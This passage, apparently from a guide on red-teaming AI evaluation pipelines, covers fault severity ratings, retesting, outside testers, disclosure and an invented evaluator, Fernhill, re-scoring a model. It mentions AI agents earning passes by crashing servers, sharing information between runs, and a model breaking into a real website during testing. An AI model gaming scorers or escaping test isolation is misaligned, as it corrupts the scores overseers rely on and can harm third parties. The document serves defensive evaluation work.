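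**Severity.** Each fault needs two ratings, one for possible harm to people and one for possible error in a published conclusion. A single scale would force the evaluator to decide, before anyone had looked at the details, whether a dangerous isolation gap that changed no scores is worse than a broken scorer that ruins a comparison but endangers no one. A person should confirm both ratings, because the model AISI used to search its own platform for weaknesses overrated the severity of many of them.

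**Deadlines** should follow from the ratings. If a fault could hurt outsiders, the affected tests should stop until someone repairs it. A fault that could change a conclusion might get a public notice within three working days and a corrected score within 30. Those numbers are only suggestions, and the consequence of missing a deadline matters more. If the faulty part automatically goes out of use, its owner has a strong reason to repair it.

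A realistic rule for retesting is to rerun all the old attacks automatically after any change to the harness, and to have people search for new ones when the model becomes more capable or gets a new tool. A full exercise after every small change would use up most evaluators' budgets. The evaluator could also write a short safety argument before each high-risk run. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* recommends requiring structured safety documents before a frontier reinforcement learning run continues, although it treats full safety cases as an aspiration for now.

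After a serious fault, restarting tests one at a time is safer than restarting them all together. OpenAI did this in August, when it assessed individual jobs before letting them resume and kept many paused until it had upgraded their environments, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. It also removed shared services that might be vulnerable.

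### In-house, mixed and outside teams

| Team | Access | Secrecy | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-house | Full, from the first day | Test questions and model details stay inside | Weak, because the team works for the organisation it criticises |
| Mixed | Wide, but on the owner's terms | Good if the work stays on site | Depends on who settles disputes and controls publication |
| Outside | Often narrow | More people and computers hold the secrets | Strongest, unless the owner chooses, pays and edits the team |

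An in-house team is the best choice for frequent retests. It knows the code and can start the same day, and the evaluator doesn't have to show its private test questions to outsiders. But team members may be reluctant to tell a colleague that a published score was wrong, so they should report to someone who didn't design the evaluation.

Ee and colleagues argued in 2024 that outside teams need enough access, independence, expertise and resources, and it is easy to provide only independence. A team that may only send prompts to a finished model can't examine a scorer or an alert queue. Giving it more access increases the security risk that RUSI studied, so the evaluator has to secure the outside team's computers as well as its own.

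In November, OpenAI began a pilot in which four outside organisations, Apollo, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, assess its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring systems from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for a secure on-site environment, access to employees, disputes, conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and publication. Including monitoring systems is particularly welcome because outsiders rarely see them.

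The arrangement should produce better findings than prompting from outside. Its independence will depend on details such as whether OpenAI can delay a report and who settles disputes. OpenAI had some control over what METR could cover and publish about the Hugging Face break-in, which shows why these details matter.

A small evaluator probably can't afford a permanent outside team. It could use its own staff for most of the work and bring in one or two outsiders each year to test the scoring and the alerts, where its own assumptions are most likely to mislead it. It could also swap testers with another evaluator, preferably one that uses different software.

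### Disclosure and legal protection

In ordinary security, a researcher who finds a flaw usually tells the owner privately, allows time for a repair and then publishes. In September 2025, UK AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre explored how far this approach could work for AI safeguards. It suits them less well because training a model to resist one bypass may leave close variants working, while a software flaw often has a definite repair. The same bypass may also work on other companies' models, so telling one developer may not be enough.

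If an evaluator publishes exactly how a scorer fails, an agent with web access could find the explanation during a test, or a later model could learn it in training. The evaluator should instead send the full details to whoever maintains the benchmark and to others who use it. The public notice can name the affected versions and scores and describe the kind of fault, which is all most readers need.

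Evaluators also need to agree on how quickly to tell a developer about an incident. AISI detected the July activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August, a day before publishing its report. The six-day delay may have been reasonable while AISI worked out what had happened, but a developer might have had other tests of the same model running. A contract could require a brief warning within 24 hours and leave the explanation until later.

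OpenAI says it investigates any failure of its safeguards, whether or not it caused harm, and discloses failures where possible and appropriate. 日本時事新聞 reports that any employee can propose an incident for publication and that an internal safety group settles disagreements. Letting every employee propose a disclosure makes it harder for one manager to suppress a finding, but the final decision still rests with the company, which the disclosure might embarrass.

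**Legal protection** for outside testers starts with written permission from whoever owns the system. Breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in the UK and the US, even if the intruder means well. In 2022 the US Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. That policy doesn't stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account. It is also unclear whether getting a chatbot to break its own rules counts as finding a security flaw.

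The EU code of practice bans retaliation only against outside evaluators of its signatories' models. Testers of other developers' models should ask for the same protection in their contracts, along with a right to publish after a fixed period. A promise not to sue does little for a tester if the developer can forbid publication indefinitely.

A developer cannot give testers permission to access a third party's systems. When a model at Irregular broke into a real website, no agreement between Irregular and OpenAI could have authorised it. The contract should therefore state who tells the affected third party, who pays for any damage and who preserves the evidence. It should also state that a tester who reports such an accident promptly keeps the contract's protection.

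### An invented example: a small evaluator with 60 days

Fernhill is an invented evaluator with six staff. It publishes scores on 120 hacking tasks, which agents attempt without internet access. One developer has promised to add safeguards to any model that scores 50% or more. Fernhill can spend 60 person-days and £2,000 of model time on red teaming this year.

| Work | Person-days |
|---|---|
| Inventory, threat model and rules of engagement | 6 |
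| Task rules | 6 |
| Scoring | 14 |
| Logs | 5 |
| Isolation | 9 |
| Alert handling | 4 |
| Planting and removing seeded faults | 5 |
| Retests | 8 |
| Reports and disclosure | 3 |

Fernhill spends the most time on scoring because it sells the score and the developer acts on it. It tests isolation first, since a failure there could hurt someone outside. If Fernhill gave its agents internet access, it should move several days from scoring to isolation. Fernhill spends most of the model time on automated attacks against a copy of the pipeline. The budget doesn't cover testing its cloud provider's systems, so Fernhill marks them as untested in the inventory and says so in its reports.

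For every attempt, the team records the version it attacked, what it expected to happen, the access it had, the hours it spent and the result. A second person confirms each fault and rates its severity. The director keeps the sealed list of ten seeded faults, and the team finds seven of them, which is consistent with a recall of about 40% to 89%. Two of the three missed faults were in the logs. This is thin evidence, but it is enough to justify a small change, so Fernhill moves two days from scoring to logs next year.

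In the alert test, staff stop four of six staged incidents within 30 minutes. The other two happen at a weekend, and staff don't see them until Monday. Fernhill keeps its published scores, because the slow responses didn't change them, but it stops running risky tests at weekends until it can pay someone to be on call.

Two other findings affect the score of a model that passed 48 of the 120 tasks, or 40%. Five of those passes were for tasks where the model had only crashed the server. The model also failed 14 other tasks because a broken tool made them impossible. Its score should be between 43 (36%), if it could do none of these 19 tasks legitimately, and 62 (52%), if it could do all of them.

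Fernhill withdraws the score, because 52% would have required the developer to add safeguards. It had written down its reasons for withdrawal before the exercise began:

- The possible error reaches a threshold that somebody uses for a decision. Fernhill counts a pass as unknown if its transcript is incomplete.
- Agents shared information between runs, and nobody can tell which results this affected.
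- The scorer makes different mistakes for different models. In that case Fernhill withdraws the ranking, and keeps any individual score it can correct.

If Fernhill found a gap in the isolation of its test environment, it would stop new tests. It would withdraw old scores only if it found that a run had used the gap, or if its records were too poor to rule that out.

Fernhill repairs the scorer and the tool, checks that honest solutions pass, and reruns the 19 tasks. The model passes three of the five and four of the 14, which gives a corrected score of 50 out of 120, or 42%. This is close to the original 40% only because the two errors nearly cancelled out, which Fernhill could not have known without the rerun. It publishes the new score with the reason for the change, and sends the details of both faults to the two other evaluators that use the same tasks.
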